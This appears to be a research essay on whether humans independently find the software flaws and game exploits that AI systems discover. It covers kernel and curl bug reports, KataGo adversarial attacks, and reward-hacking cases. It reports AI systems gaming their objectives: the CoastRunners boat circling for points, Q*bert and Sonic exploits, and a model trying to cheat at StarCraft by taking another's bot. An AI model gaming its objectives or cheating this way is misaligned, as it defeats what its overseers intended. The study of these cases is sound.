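Attacks that start before publication are better evidence of independent discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that about 23% of all the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the same half-year showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication. If that share applied to the 14, about three would qualify, or 0.3% of the 1,061. Even those three might not be independent discoveries, because a patch released before the catalogue entry can reveal the flaw. But the 0.3% would also exclude any attackers who had found a flaw and not yet used it, or had used it without anyone noticing.

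In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) looked for the same overlap on a larger scale by studying 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview. The number of vulnerabilities these firms disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month for the whole group. The number of flaws already under attack when the firms disclosed them didn't change significantly either. Mosk concludes that attackers weren't using the additional flaws.

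This is evidence against a large overlap with flaws in active use, though it can't exclude a moderate one, because exploited flaws are so rare that the data rule out a doubling but not a smaller change. Also, when a firm finds a flaw by scanning its own code, it almost by definition didn't find that flaw by detecting an attack. If attackers already secretly had many of the same flaws, the fixes should eventually leave them with fewer to use. Mosk's data end too soon to show this, because attackers had probably prepared most of that period's attacks before the firms got the model.

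### Whether people would have found them soon

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who did not have Mythos Preview. After the 13 firms got access, those who had previously searched only the firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China.

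The firms' AI may have been finding flaws that these people would otherwise have reported, which would imply a substantial overlap. Or these people may have expected more competition and moved elsewhere, in which case they would have found fewer flaws even if the AI's finds were entirely different from theirs. Mosk thinks they probably shifted their effort to other code, which is compatible with either explanation. The decline also continued a drift that began in 2025, so the model may not have caused all of it.

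The firms' disclosures give some support to the idea that people and AI find a similar mix of flaws. Disclosures rose by similar proportions for flaws that an automatic test can confirm and for flaws that require understanding what the software is supposed to do, such as missing permission checks. But each kind includes both easy and hard flaws, and the totals include reports from outsiders, so the similar increases don't show that the AI's finds were as easy as the human ones.

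The firms' software still had many bugs left to find. While the established researchers were reporting less, total outside reports to the 13 firms roughly tripled, and most of the increase came from people with no published finds in 2024. Mosk's data don't show how many of these newcomers used publicly available AI models.

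## Duplicate reports when many people use similar AI tools

By spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software were receiving reports of the same flaw from several people at once, and they blamed AI. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, raised the problem on a public security mailing list on 28 April. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described an endless stream of reports from people using large language models (LLMs). Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find whatever an LLM had found.

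The maintainers were mostly seeing people with AI find the same flaws as other people with AI. Such overlap can become very common even if people without AI find no more flaws than before. If "anyone else" included people working without AI, the overlap rate would be close to 100%.

### Samba and the Linux kernel

The closest figure to a duplicate rate comes from Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, who wrote that Samba was getting more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, saw independent groups using LLMs report the same flaw during an embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before a fix comes out. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, saw different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

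In May, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote new guidance on security bugs and AI use, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. *Security bugs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" in a message that GamingOnLinux reprinted. He told anyone who had found one that somebody else probably had too.

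Taken literally, that last claim requires a rate above 50%, but Bagnall estimates a third. Unreported discoveries could account for the gap, but nobody can count them. Torvalds was offering a working rule for handling reports, which may be sensible even if the true rate is well below half.

The growing number of reports also makes duplicates more noticeable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, Tarreau said in March that the kernel's security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. At that rate, maintainers would see a duplicate every day or two even if only 10% were duplicates. TechSpot (2026) reports that catalogued vulnerabilities also rose, from about 500 per kernel release to nearly 2,000.

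Some of the kernel's duplicate reports wouldn't count as rediscoveries in the studies of human researchers, because those studies stopped counting when a fix came out. Torvalds complained that maintainers spend their time telling people that the bug they reported was fixed a week or a month ago.

### A third, compared with the human baseline

Bagnall's figure of one third is well above the 4% to 14% researchers measured for browsers before AI tools became common, and above the 22% for Android. It appears to be a share of bugs rather than of reports, so it is more comparable to those rates than to the duplicate shares bounty programmes publish. If a third of Samba's bugs had exactly two reports each and the rest had one, duplicates would make up a quarter of all valid reports. The corresponding shares were 15% for Chromium and 21% for Firefox.

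Even so, the comparison is loose. Bagnall was giving an impression, and "maybe a third" could describe ten bugs out of 30, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 53%. Bagnall also didn't say whether reports that arrive after a fix count as duplicates. Ozment emailed finders to check that they had worked separately, whereas a busy maintainer has little reason to ask whether two reporters know each other. There is also no earlier figure for Samba, so part of the gap may come from differences between a file server and a browser.

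Duplicates were also common in some software long before AI. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* cites a 2009 Windows flaw that at least six people or teams found independently. The rise in 2026 may therefore be smaller than it felt to maintainers, though their accounts are too consistent to dismiss.

### How the rate can rise without unaided humans finding more

Suppose that people working without AI find 40 flaws in a program, and that four of those flaws have two independent finders, a rediscovery rate of 10%. Dozens of other people then run the same AI model on the program and report 20 flaws, each reported by at least two of them. The people working without AI had also found two of those 20, but each of the two had only one finder among them.

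The program now has 58 known flaws, and 24 of them have more than one finder, so the rediscovery rate has risen to 41%. But the people working without AI have found only the same flaws as before, which include two of the AI's 20 finds, an overlap rate of 10%. Using the 41% as the chance that humans would find an AI's discoveries would overstate that chance by a factor of about four.

People who use the same model share its strengths and blind spots, and many of them probably give it similar instructions. In the mailing-list discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that any LLM will give similar answers to people who ask similar questions. Torvalds likewise blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

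The models are unlikely to be learning about these flaws from one another's reports. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Greg Dahlman, another developer, points out that embargoes last at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model. A private report from last week therefore couldn't have been in a model's training data, though a model that can search the web might still find a public fix.

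Bagnall also observed that Samba's invalid reports were each wrong in a different way. This complicates the shared-tools explanation, because if the models were simply giving everyone the same answers, their false alarms should repeat too. The valid reports may instead converge because the flaws are real and some are easy to find, in which case a skilled person might find many of them as well. However, there are many more ways to be wrong about a program than there are real flaws in it, so false alarms would repeat less often in any case.

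Having more searchers would also raise the rate of duplicate reports, even if each used a different tool. Many of these searchers start from the same announced flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who take each newly announced flaw and ask their models to look for similar mistakes nearby. The duplicate rate alone can't separate the effects of shared models, more searchers and shared leads.

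### Dirty Frag

The best-documented duplicate of the period concerns Dirty Frag, two flaws in the Linux kernel that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. One is in code that handles encrypted network traffic, and the other is in a protocol that a distributed file system uses. They count as two vulnerabilities because they have separate fixes and catalogue numbers.

Reconix, a security firm, reconstructed the sequence from public records. Hyunwoo Kim reported the file-system flaw to the kernel's security team on 29 April 2026 and the encryption flaw on 30 April, and posted a patch for each on a public mailing list. Nine hours after Kim's second report, Kuan-Ting Chen reported the encryption flaw too, with a working demonstration. On 4 May Chen posted a different patch, and the maintainers eventually adopted its approach.

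Kim and the Linux distributors had agreed to keep the details secret until 12 May, but the fix was public. After a maintainer added it to the kernel's networking code, the security researcher Brad Spengler pointed out that it resembled the fix for Copy Fail, a serious kernel flaw made public at the end of April. Someone using the name SiCk then worked out the flaw from the fix, built an attack and published it on 7 May. Kim released the full details the same day, before all the patches were ready.

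Chen's report was probably an independent find, but SiCk's attack was derived from the public fix. SiCk (2026) explained this in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, and also said that SiCk had known nothing of the embargo or of Kim's work. SiCk therefore worked independently of Kim, but had a direct hint about the flaw from the fix. The iTnews headline still called this "parallel bug discovery". Sam James (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, had seen people confused about whether the attack had leaked from inside the embargo, and thanked SiCk for making clear that it had not. James also thought the case showed how quickly people now turn fixes into attacks.

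The independence of Chen's report is also slightly in doubt, because Kim's patch for the same flaw was already on a public list that day. Nine hours would be enough to notice the patch and build a demonstration from it, though Reconix describes the report as independent.

Chance is a poor explanation for the timing. The faulty encryption code dated from January 2017. If people found the flaw at random about once every nine years, the chance of a second find within nine hours of the first would be about one in 9,000. Copy Fail is the most likely common cause, since it belongs to the same family of flaws and researchers had just learned from it what to look for.

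People often tell this as a story about AI, on thin evidence. SiCk told iTnews that no AI was involved in the discovery. It is unclear whether Kim or Chen used any, so their overlap could be between two people working without AI, two using it, or one of each. AI did play a part in the background, because the security firm Theori had used its own AI tools to find Copy Fail. According to The Record, Theori said at the time that its scanning had found other flaws in the same area of the kernel, which it had reported privately. If those included either half of Dirty Frag, an AI system had also found that half.

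### What curl's reports show

curl provides better numbers on AI-assisted reports, though not on duplicates. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. It had received hundreds within a few months, and every one involved AI to some extent. Stenberg also noticed duplicates that matched in more detail than he thought people could have produced by themselves.

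If every report involves AI, curl's duplicate reports provide no evidence about what people find without it. They also suggest that fewer and fewer unaided people are left to compare with AI, at least among those who submit reports. A study of curl in 2026 that labelled everyone outside the AI companies "human" would mostly measure how often AI tools find the same bugs.

But the tools don't all find the same things in curl. Over eight to ten months, scans by AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Claude Mythos Preview then searched the repaired code in May and found the one vulnerability mentioned earlier, plus about 20 ordinary bugs. These results don't give an overlap rate, because the bugs each tool found had been fixed before the next tool scanned the code. Mythos might have found most of the earlier bugs if they had still been there.

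Stenberg expected curl to publish about 30 vulnerabilities by the middle of the year, and by November the project had confirmed 81, which leaves about 50 for the second half. New code will have introduced some of these, but if even half were already present in May, the Mythos scan found fewer than one in twenty of the vulnerabilities that it and later searchers found in total.

In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find an especially serious flaw in how curl handles HTTP/2, a common web protocol. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The May scan had covered HTTP/2 and found no memory-safety flaws anywhere in curl. If this flaw was already there in May, two searches of the same code with Anthropic's models gave different results.

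In November the same scanner sent curl another 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards. Those categories account for all 45, so apparently none duplicated a problem already waiting for a fix, even though many people were searching curl with AI. Stenberg still thought that somebody else would probably have found these flaws if Anthropic hadn't. That is plausible over a long enough period, but the 45 reports offer little evidence that anyone was about to find them.

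It will be harder from now on to check how often people find the same flaw independently. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes curl's decision to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October, and the Linux kernel's rule for AI-found bugs also makes them public. Reporters can now see what others have found, which should save maintainers work, but people who see a flaw on the public list either won't report it again or will file reports that aren't independent.

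### How far different models agree

Different models find the same flaws most often when someone has already chosen the code for them. AISLE isolated the relevant code for a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found and showed it to eight small, cheap models, all of which detected the flaw. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* takes this as a sign that many more people will soon make the same discoveries. But the models didn't have to search for the code, and choosing the right few lines from an entire operating system may be most of the work. ARTEMIS also did much better with detailed hints.

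Two OpenAI models also agreed closely in the test on 265 code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. GPT-6 sol found 97% of the vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol found, compared with the 76% expected if their results had been independent. The same changes were probably easy for both models, but both were told which change to examine.

Models from rival companies can agree just as closely. In the scan of recent smart contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found the same two new flaws. Two is a small number, but the models would be extremely unlikely to pick the same two contracts out of 2,849 by chance. Both models examined every contract, so neither could miss a flaw because it had skipped that contract.

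In a large program, what a model finds depends more on where it looks. Copies of Mythos Preview had to start from different files to avoid finding the same bugs, yet only one of about a thousand runs found the serious OpenBSD flaw, partly because most of the others were examining other code. Two people using the same model might therefore both report the obvious flaws within a day, while only one finds the difficult flaw. This would fit both the kernel's same-day duplicates and the lack of duplicates among curl's 45 findings.

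A proper test would run several models many times on one fixed version of a program, count findings as the same flaw when the same fix resolves them, and give unaided professionals the same version. The results would show whether people also find the flaws that every model finds. If they do, a flaw that many people report using AI is one that an unaided human is likely to have found.

### Weaknesses in cryptography that two companies found

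On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about a possible duplicate with much higher stakes. Each company had been testing unreleased models, and their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in cryptography that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there to find. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

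The statement doesn't establish that the companies found the same flaws. They might have found one flaw twice, two flaws in one algorithm, or flaws in unrelated algorithms. The companies didn't name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates.

Officials' remarks also leave it unclear whether both companies found the same thing. American agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spoke of "a discovery" that was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The singular might mean that the companies made the same discovery, but Whitehouse may have been speaking loosely, or Britain may have heard about only one find.

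If the companies did find the same weakness, it would be a striking case of two AI systems finding something that cryptographers had not published, but weak evidence of how often humans find what AI finds. Both companies were testing very capable models on cryptography in the same few months, so a match between them would be less surprising than a match with an unaided mathematician. We also can't rule out that someone found the weakness earlier and kept it secret, as IBM's designers did with differential cryptanalysis.

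Both companies have restricted access to the findings, so someone could still find the weaknesses independently. But cryptographers now know that the weaknesses exist. The National Security Agency has also told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several widely used methods, without saying that any of them is broken. A human who finds one of the weaknesses next year may have done all the mathematics alone but started looking because of the announcement.

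## Glitches and winning strategies in games, and what players already knew

Nobody patches a game cartridge from 1985, so players can search it for glitches for decades. They also tend to publish what they find, because glitches that save time show up in their recorded runs. This makes old games a good place to check whether people already knew what an AI found. The drawback is that many famous AI finds became famous because they looked strange.

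### How speedrunners search

*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 237 known glitches in four classic Super Mario games. The researchers sorted the glitches using standard lists of software weaknesses, but had to add seven new types that seem specific to games.

Players find some glitches by accident and others through persistent testing. In the forum thread *Your glitch discoveries*, one player describes exploring a "garbage area", where a Game Boy game treats unrelated parts of its memory as level scenery. Breaking a block there changes a value in memory. A friend who had mapped the area kept saying it was useless to look around, but the player continued and found a value that makes the game finish early.

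The thread is on a site for tool-assisted speedruns. People make these runs by choosing every button press in advance, frame by frame, usually on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. An old console responds the same way to the same inputs, so anyone with the list of button presses can replay a glitch and confirm it.

Some famous glitches took players many years to find. *Ocarina of Time*, a Zelda game, came out in 1998. Zelda Dungeon's *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes* credits two runners with a 2012 route that warps from the first dungeon to the final castle. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues) mentions a glitch that a speedrunner found in *Super Mario Bros.* 40 years after its release. The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE* covers another new glitch, in the game's 1986 sequel. In October 2026, Kaneko's *『どうぶつの森＋』海外版にて「任意コード実行」バグが発見される* reported a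 bug that lets players run their own code in *Animal Crossing*, which went on sale outside Japan in 2002. Glitch hunters could have had help from AI by 2026, so the most recent finds are weaker evidence of how long unaided people take.

Players are also poor judges of whether they have found the fastest route. Notes for a later run on TASVideos read, "We all thought Ganondoor would remain the fastest way", referring to the 2012 route. A glitch found in 2015 saved a little over a minute in an unofficial tool-assisted run. Zelda Dungeon reports that a runner set a world record with the old route in May 2023, although another runner had posted a video in 2017 experimenting with a different kind of glitch that pointed to a faster route. A glitch can therefore be public for years before players realize that it allows a faster route.

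People find glitches faster when they know what to try. Speedrunners were breaking a remake of *Ocarina of Time* by 8 November 2026, and Kotzer (2026), in *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways*, describes the hunt as moving "in record time". The speedrunners had decades of experience with the original, so their pace is a poor guide to how quickly people would find flaws in an unfamiliar game.

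*Super Mario Bros.* has had an enormous number of players, yet a major glitch went unnoticed for four decades. So if only an AI is said to have found some glitch in an obscure game, players' failure to find it in 35 years is weak evidence that they couldn't.

### When runners use machines

Speedrunners sometimes search for glitches by brute force. In *fuzz testing for finding glitches*, a runner describes feeding random button presses to *Pulseman*, a Sega game. The character soon jumped through a diagonal surface in a way the runner hadn't thought possible. The runner then built a proper fuzzer, which found a new glitch for jumping about 16 pixels higher than normal and the first half of a movement glitch that runners already used.

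The runner found the higher jump with a fuzzer, so it is hard to say whether it counts as a human find. It does if fuzzers are among people's usual tools, as they are for security researchers. But if a company had run the same fuzzer and published the result, we would probably call the jump a machine find that humans had missed.

Antithesis, which sells automated software testing, runs a more elaborate version of this search and practises on Nintendo games from the 1980s. *My quest to see all of Tetris* (Grieser, 2026) explains the method. The system tries short bursts of random inputs from known points in a game, measures the effect of each burst, and saves the situations that look useful for a goal its engineers have set. It then starts later bursts from those situations. The system has no information from speedrunning forums, so when it repeats a known glitch, it has found it independently.

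Antithesis reports that its system found two glitches in *The Legend of Zelda* that speedrunners often use, block clipping and "khananakey". The system also got the hero into the status display at the top of the screen. This doesn't help with speedrunning, so it is unclear whether any runner had seen it before. In *Metroid*, Antithesis reports, the system used bomb explosions to jump to places it wasn't yet supposed to reach, a favourite technique of speedrunners. It also passed through walls into a room that doesn't exist.

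In *Gradius*, a spaceship game, the system learned to stay alive but not to aim. Antithesis found that this didn't matter, because each of the seven bosses leaves if the player survives long enough. Outlasting the bosses is a degenerate strategy, and experienced players may well have known it, since anyone who takes long enough to fight a boss will see it leave.

Antithesis says the *Metroid* run found "lots of bugs" but names only a few. A writer is more likely to mention a glitch that speedrunners have already named, so these posts probably make the share of bugs that players already knew about look larger than it was.

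### Comparing testers on the same game

A direct comparison would have people and an automated tester play the same game, then check which bugs both found. Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) did part of this in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*. They created three small games with 45 bugs across 12 levels and collected 427 play sessions from human testers. Their automated testers performed about as well as the people.

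The main comparison, though, is between the numbers of bugs found, and similar totals don't show that both sides found the same bugs. The researchers also planted the bugs themselves, so, as in hacking contests, people already knew about all of them.

Fujinuma and colleagues compared language models with human speedrunners on ten games. In *Pokémon Blue*, the fastest model, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames to reach the first badge, about four times as long as the human record of roughly 40,435. That record comes from a category that bans glitches, so the gap is due to ordinary play and isn't evidence that humans know glitches that AI doesn't. Much of the model's lost time came from two blackouts, which happen when the player loses a battle and returns to the last healing point.

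Their experiment on *Super Mario Bros.* is closer to a test of discovery. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol a tool-assisted run from 2003 and 200 attempts to improve it. The model saved three frames out of 18,834, or about a twentieth of a second. People had since replaced that run with faster ones, so they may well have found the same saving. A second experiment combined two very fast runs and saved 26 frames, a result that depends even more directly on people's earlier work.

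A language model may also have read about a game's glitches. Fujinuma and colleagues tested this by pairing *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a similar but much less famous game. Starting from a working route, the best model cut the time by 24.4% in *Pokémon* but only 5.9% in *Tuxemon*. Part of the difference may be that *Tuxemon* is harder, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why the models' ranking also changed. The stronger models OpenAI has since released would have the same problem.

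Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reports a more obvious case of borrowing. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra tried to get ahead in the strategy game by taking a bot a person had written. People thought of using somebody else's program long before AI did, and the case provides no evidence about flaws in *StarCraft* itself.

People can also get further into a game than a machine search. Antithesis named a conference room "Tetris" in 2021 after deciding it had beaten the game. On 21 December 2023, 13-year-old Willis Gibson became the first person to beat the Nintendo version, according to Popular Science's *Is Tetris infinite?*. Another teenager later reached "rebirth", where the level counter passes 255 and returns to zero, on a copy modified to prevent crashes. Early in 2026, Grieser's search still could not get past level 160. It eventually reached rebirth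 on the unmodified game.

### Systems that learned to score

The best-known AI discoveries come from systems that learned by trying to raise a score. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. DeepMind's game-playing system (Mnih et al., 2015) learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and destroy many bricks. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports a similar strategy found by a simple form of evolutionary search. Human players had been tunnelling since the 1970s. Tunnelling also may not be an exploit at all, since sending the ball behind the wall is arguably just good play.

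Chrabaszcz and colleagues found two odd strategies in the Atari version of *Q\*bert*, a game about hopping around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. In one, the program finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, the blocks began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

The trick was unreliable. The same trained program scored nearly a million in eight of 30 test runs but got a low score in the other 22, so its average was only about 263,000.

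BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* says no human is believed to have found the tricks the program used, but doesn't say how anyone checked. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but he didn't know the Atari version's code and doubted that the arcade game would do the same. His reply supports calling the behaviour a bug, but doesn't show whether players of the Atari version had seen it.

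LS650 (2018) started a thread about the AI's Qbert exploit, *ai beats qbert in all new way*, on a forum for Atari enthusiasts. One member suspected a fault in the emulator, in which case nobody playing on a real console could have found the bug. Another, Mr SQL, replied, "I saw this mode on the real hardware once", but didn't know what had triggered it. This is a single recollection with no recording. If it is accurate, a person found the bug before the AI did but couldn't repeat it. That is much less useful than a speedrunner's glitch, and fairly similar to a program that failed 22 times out of 30.

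In the program's other *Q\*bert* strategy, the character jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed and died. The points for killing the enemy earned an extra life, which replaced the one the character had lost, and the program repeated this indefinitely. Luring that enemy over the edge is a normal part of the game, so the loop differs only slightly from what every player does, but a person playing for fun has little reason to use it.

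Motive may also explain why there is no well-known record of a person finding the *CoastRunners* exploit before an AI did. *CoastRunners* is a boat race that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how OpenAI's program, instead of finishing the race, circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average. Most people given a boat race will try to win it. If told to get as many points as possible, many of them would probably have noticed the reappearing targets.

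In 2018 OpenAI's Retro Contest invited people to train programs to play levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. The score rewarded moving right, and one program learned to do so by slipping through walls. Speedrunners had used wall glitches in the Sonic games for years, so they knew this kind of exploit. It isn't clear that they had used the same faulty code at the same place, which the fix test would require.

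In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers eventually learned to climb on a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, which the researchers hadn't expected. No human had found this trick, but the simulation existed only for the experiment, so there was no community of human players to find it.

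Go-Explore, an exploration method that Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, often appears alongside these cases. Its best run in *Montezuma's Revenge* scored nearly 18 million points, compared with a human record of about 1.2 million. But a higher score alone doesn't identify an exploit, so there is no specific technique to look for in players' records.

### The attack on KataGo

The most informative case comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo so that the adversary would learn KataGo's particular weaknesses.

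Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary's first trick was to get KataGo to pass too early. KataGo's evaluation put it far ahead at that point, but it was losing under the scoring rules used for computer play. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The trick worked mostly when KataGo wasn't searching ahead, and a simple rule against passing too soon stopped it completely.

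Wang and colleagues added that rule and trained the adversary again. This took about 100 times as much computing and produced a much stronger attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the ring. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the program counts the same open spaces more than once as it reads around a loop, and so evaluates the ring as safe.

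Searching further ahead helped KataGo only somewhat:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 2022 version | No search | 100% |
| Strongest 2022 version | 4,096 | 97% |
| Strongest 2022 version | 1 million | 82% |
| Strongest 2022 version | 10 million | 72% |

A visit is roughly one position examined while choosing a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo already plays much better than the best humans. The last two rates come from 50 games each.

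The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is good evidence that the adversary found a specific exploit rather than a better way to play Go.

### What Go players knew, and what they learned

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's co-authors, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The 95% interval for that win rate is about 68% to nearly 100%. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free moves at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent.

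Once people understood the attack, they could apply it more widely than the program that discovered it. The adversary had learned to beat KataGo, and without further training it won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Pelrine had learned an idea that works on programs of this type and beat Leela Zero too. Other people have since used ring attacks on several top programs.

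A skilled human could carry out the attack, but apparently nobody had found it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and to analyse games. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either attack.

People did know that Go programs had weaknesses. Programs could misread ladders, which are long forced chases across the board that beginners learn early. They sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to die, and they mishandled some complicated openings. KataGo's developers had fixed several of these weaknesses by hand. Michael Dennis, another co-author, had also constructed a board position that is easy for a person to win but that KataGo, playing against itself, lost 40% of the time. That position inspired the project, and a machine then completed the search.

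It is less certain whether anyone had noticed the ring weakness itself. Wang and colleagues include it in a list of known failures, which draws largely on discussions with Wu. They say they learned of it only after training the adversary, and that nobody had known a player could exploit it consistently. Someone may therefore have seen a program misjudge a ring without realising that a player could use this to win games.

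Players could easily have missed the attack because rings rarely form in normal play. To search for it, they would have had to play many strange, losing games against a program they were using to get better at Go. Although people played a great deal of Go during the three years of public use, they probably did very little searching for exploits of this kind.

A second AI team was looking for exploits at about the same time. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits. Because the two teams used similar methods, their work resembles people with similar AI tools finding bugs in the same week. The results don't show that both attackers used the same weakness.

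### Why the fix didn't hold

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its practice games from positions, chosen by Wu by hand, in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 games when KataGo used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

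Later versions of KataGo were also vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to its training. Another adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, using a larger, oblong ring.

These repeated failures make the fix test awkward to apply. If a fix defines an exploit, each new ring shape that still works after the last fix is a new exploit, and an AI can keep finding more for as long as people are willing to train it. Pelrine would presumably call them all the same trick. A similar choice arises in software when one patch covers only some of the ways to trigger a flaw. For an overlap rate, it makes more sense to count the ring attacks as one exploit, because a person who understands one can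 easily understand the others.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Grandmasters had been looking for strong chess moves for a very long time, whereas hardly anyone had been looking for ways to trap KataGo. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used in chess but people didn't. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to particular choices of move, and kept those that they could teach to another program and that differed from patterns in human games.

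Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. With so few participants, ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that humans could learn the ideas.

If the ideas were new, they provide stronger evidence than the KataGo attack does that people tend to miss some things even when they try hard. But they aren't exploits, since a strong chess move doesn't depend on a flaw in the rules or in a particular opponent. The researchers also selected the ideas for being unusual and teachable, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of AlphaZero's ideas people already had or could never learn.

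### How many of the finds people already had

The table below lists 15 finds from the cases above. A find counts as known if people already knew the same trick or, for Sonic, the same kind of trick.

| Machine find | Type of search | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* tunnel | Learning | Known before |
| *CoastRunners* circling boat | Learning | No human find known |
| *Q\*bert* scoring bug | Evolutionary | No confirmed human find; one reported sighting |
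| *Q\*bert* extra-life loop | Evolutionary | No human find known |
| Sonic wall glitch | Learning | Known before, at least in kind |
| Hide-and-seek box riding | Learning | No human find known; no human players |
| KataGo early pass | Learning | No human find known |
| KataGo ring attack | Learning | People used it only after the AI did |
| *Zelda* block clipping | Fuzzing | Known before |
| *Zelda* khananakey | Fuzzing | Known before |
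| *Zelda* status display glitch | Fuzzing | Unclear |
| *Metroid* bomb jumping out of order | Fuzzing | Known before |
| *Gradius* waiting out bosses | Fuzzing | Unclear |
| *Pulseman* movement glitch | Fuzzing | Known before |
| *Pulseman* higher jump | Fuzzing | A person learned it from the fuzzer |

If the two unclear cases are left out, people already knew six of 13, or 46%. The 95% interval is about 19% to 75%, but it assumes the cases are a random sample, which they aren't.

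Reasonable people could also classify some cases differently. If players already knew both unclear tricks and Mr SQL really saw the *Q\*bert* bug, the rate is nine of 15, or 60%. If players knew neither trick and the Sonic program used a different flaw from the speedrunners, the rate is five of 15, or 33%.

People already knew two of the eight tricks (25%) that learning or evolutionary systems found, but four of the five clear cases (80%) from fuzzing. This difference probably has more to do with publicity than with the methods. Researchers and journalists write about a learning system's trick because it is surprising, which rules out tricks that every player knows. Antithesis, by contrast, had a reason to mention glitches that speedrunners would recognise.

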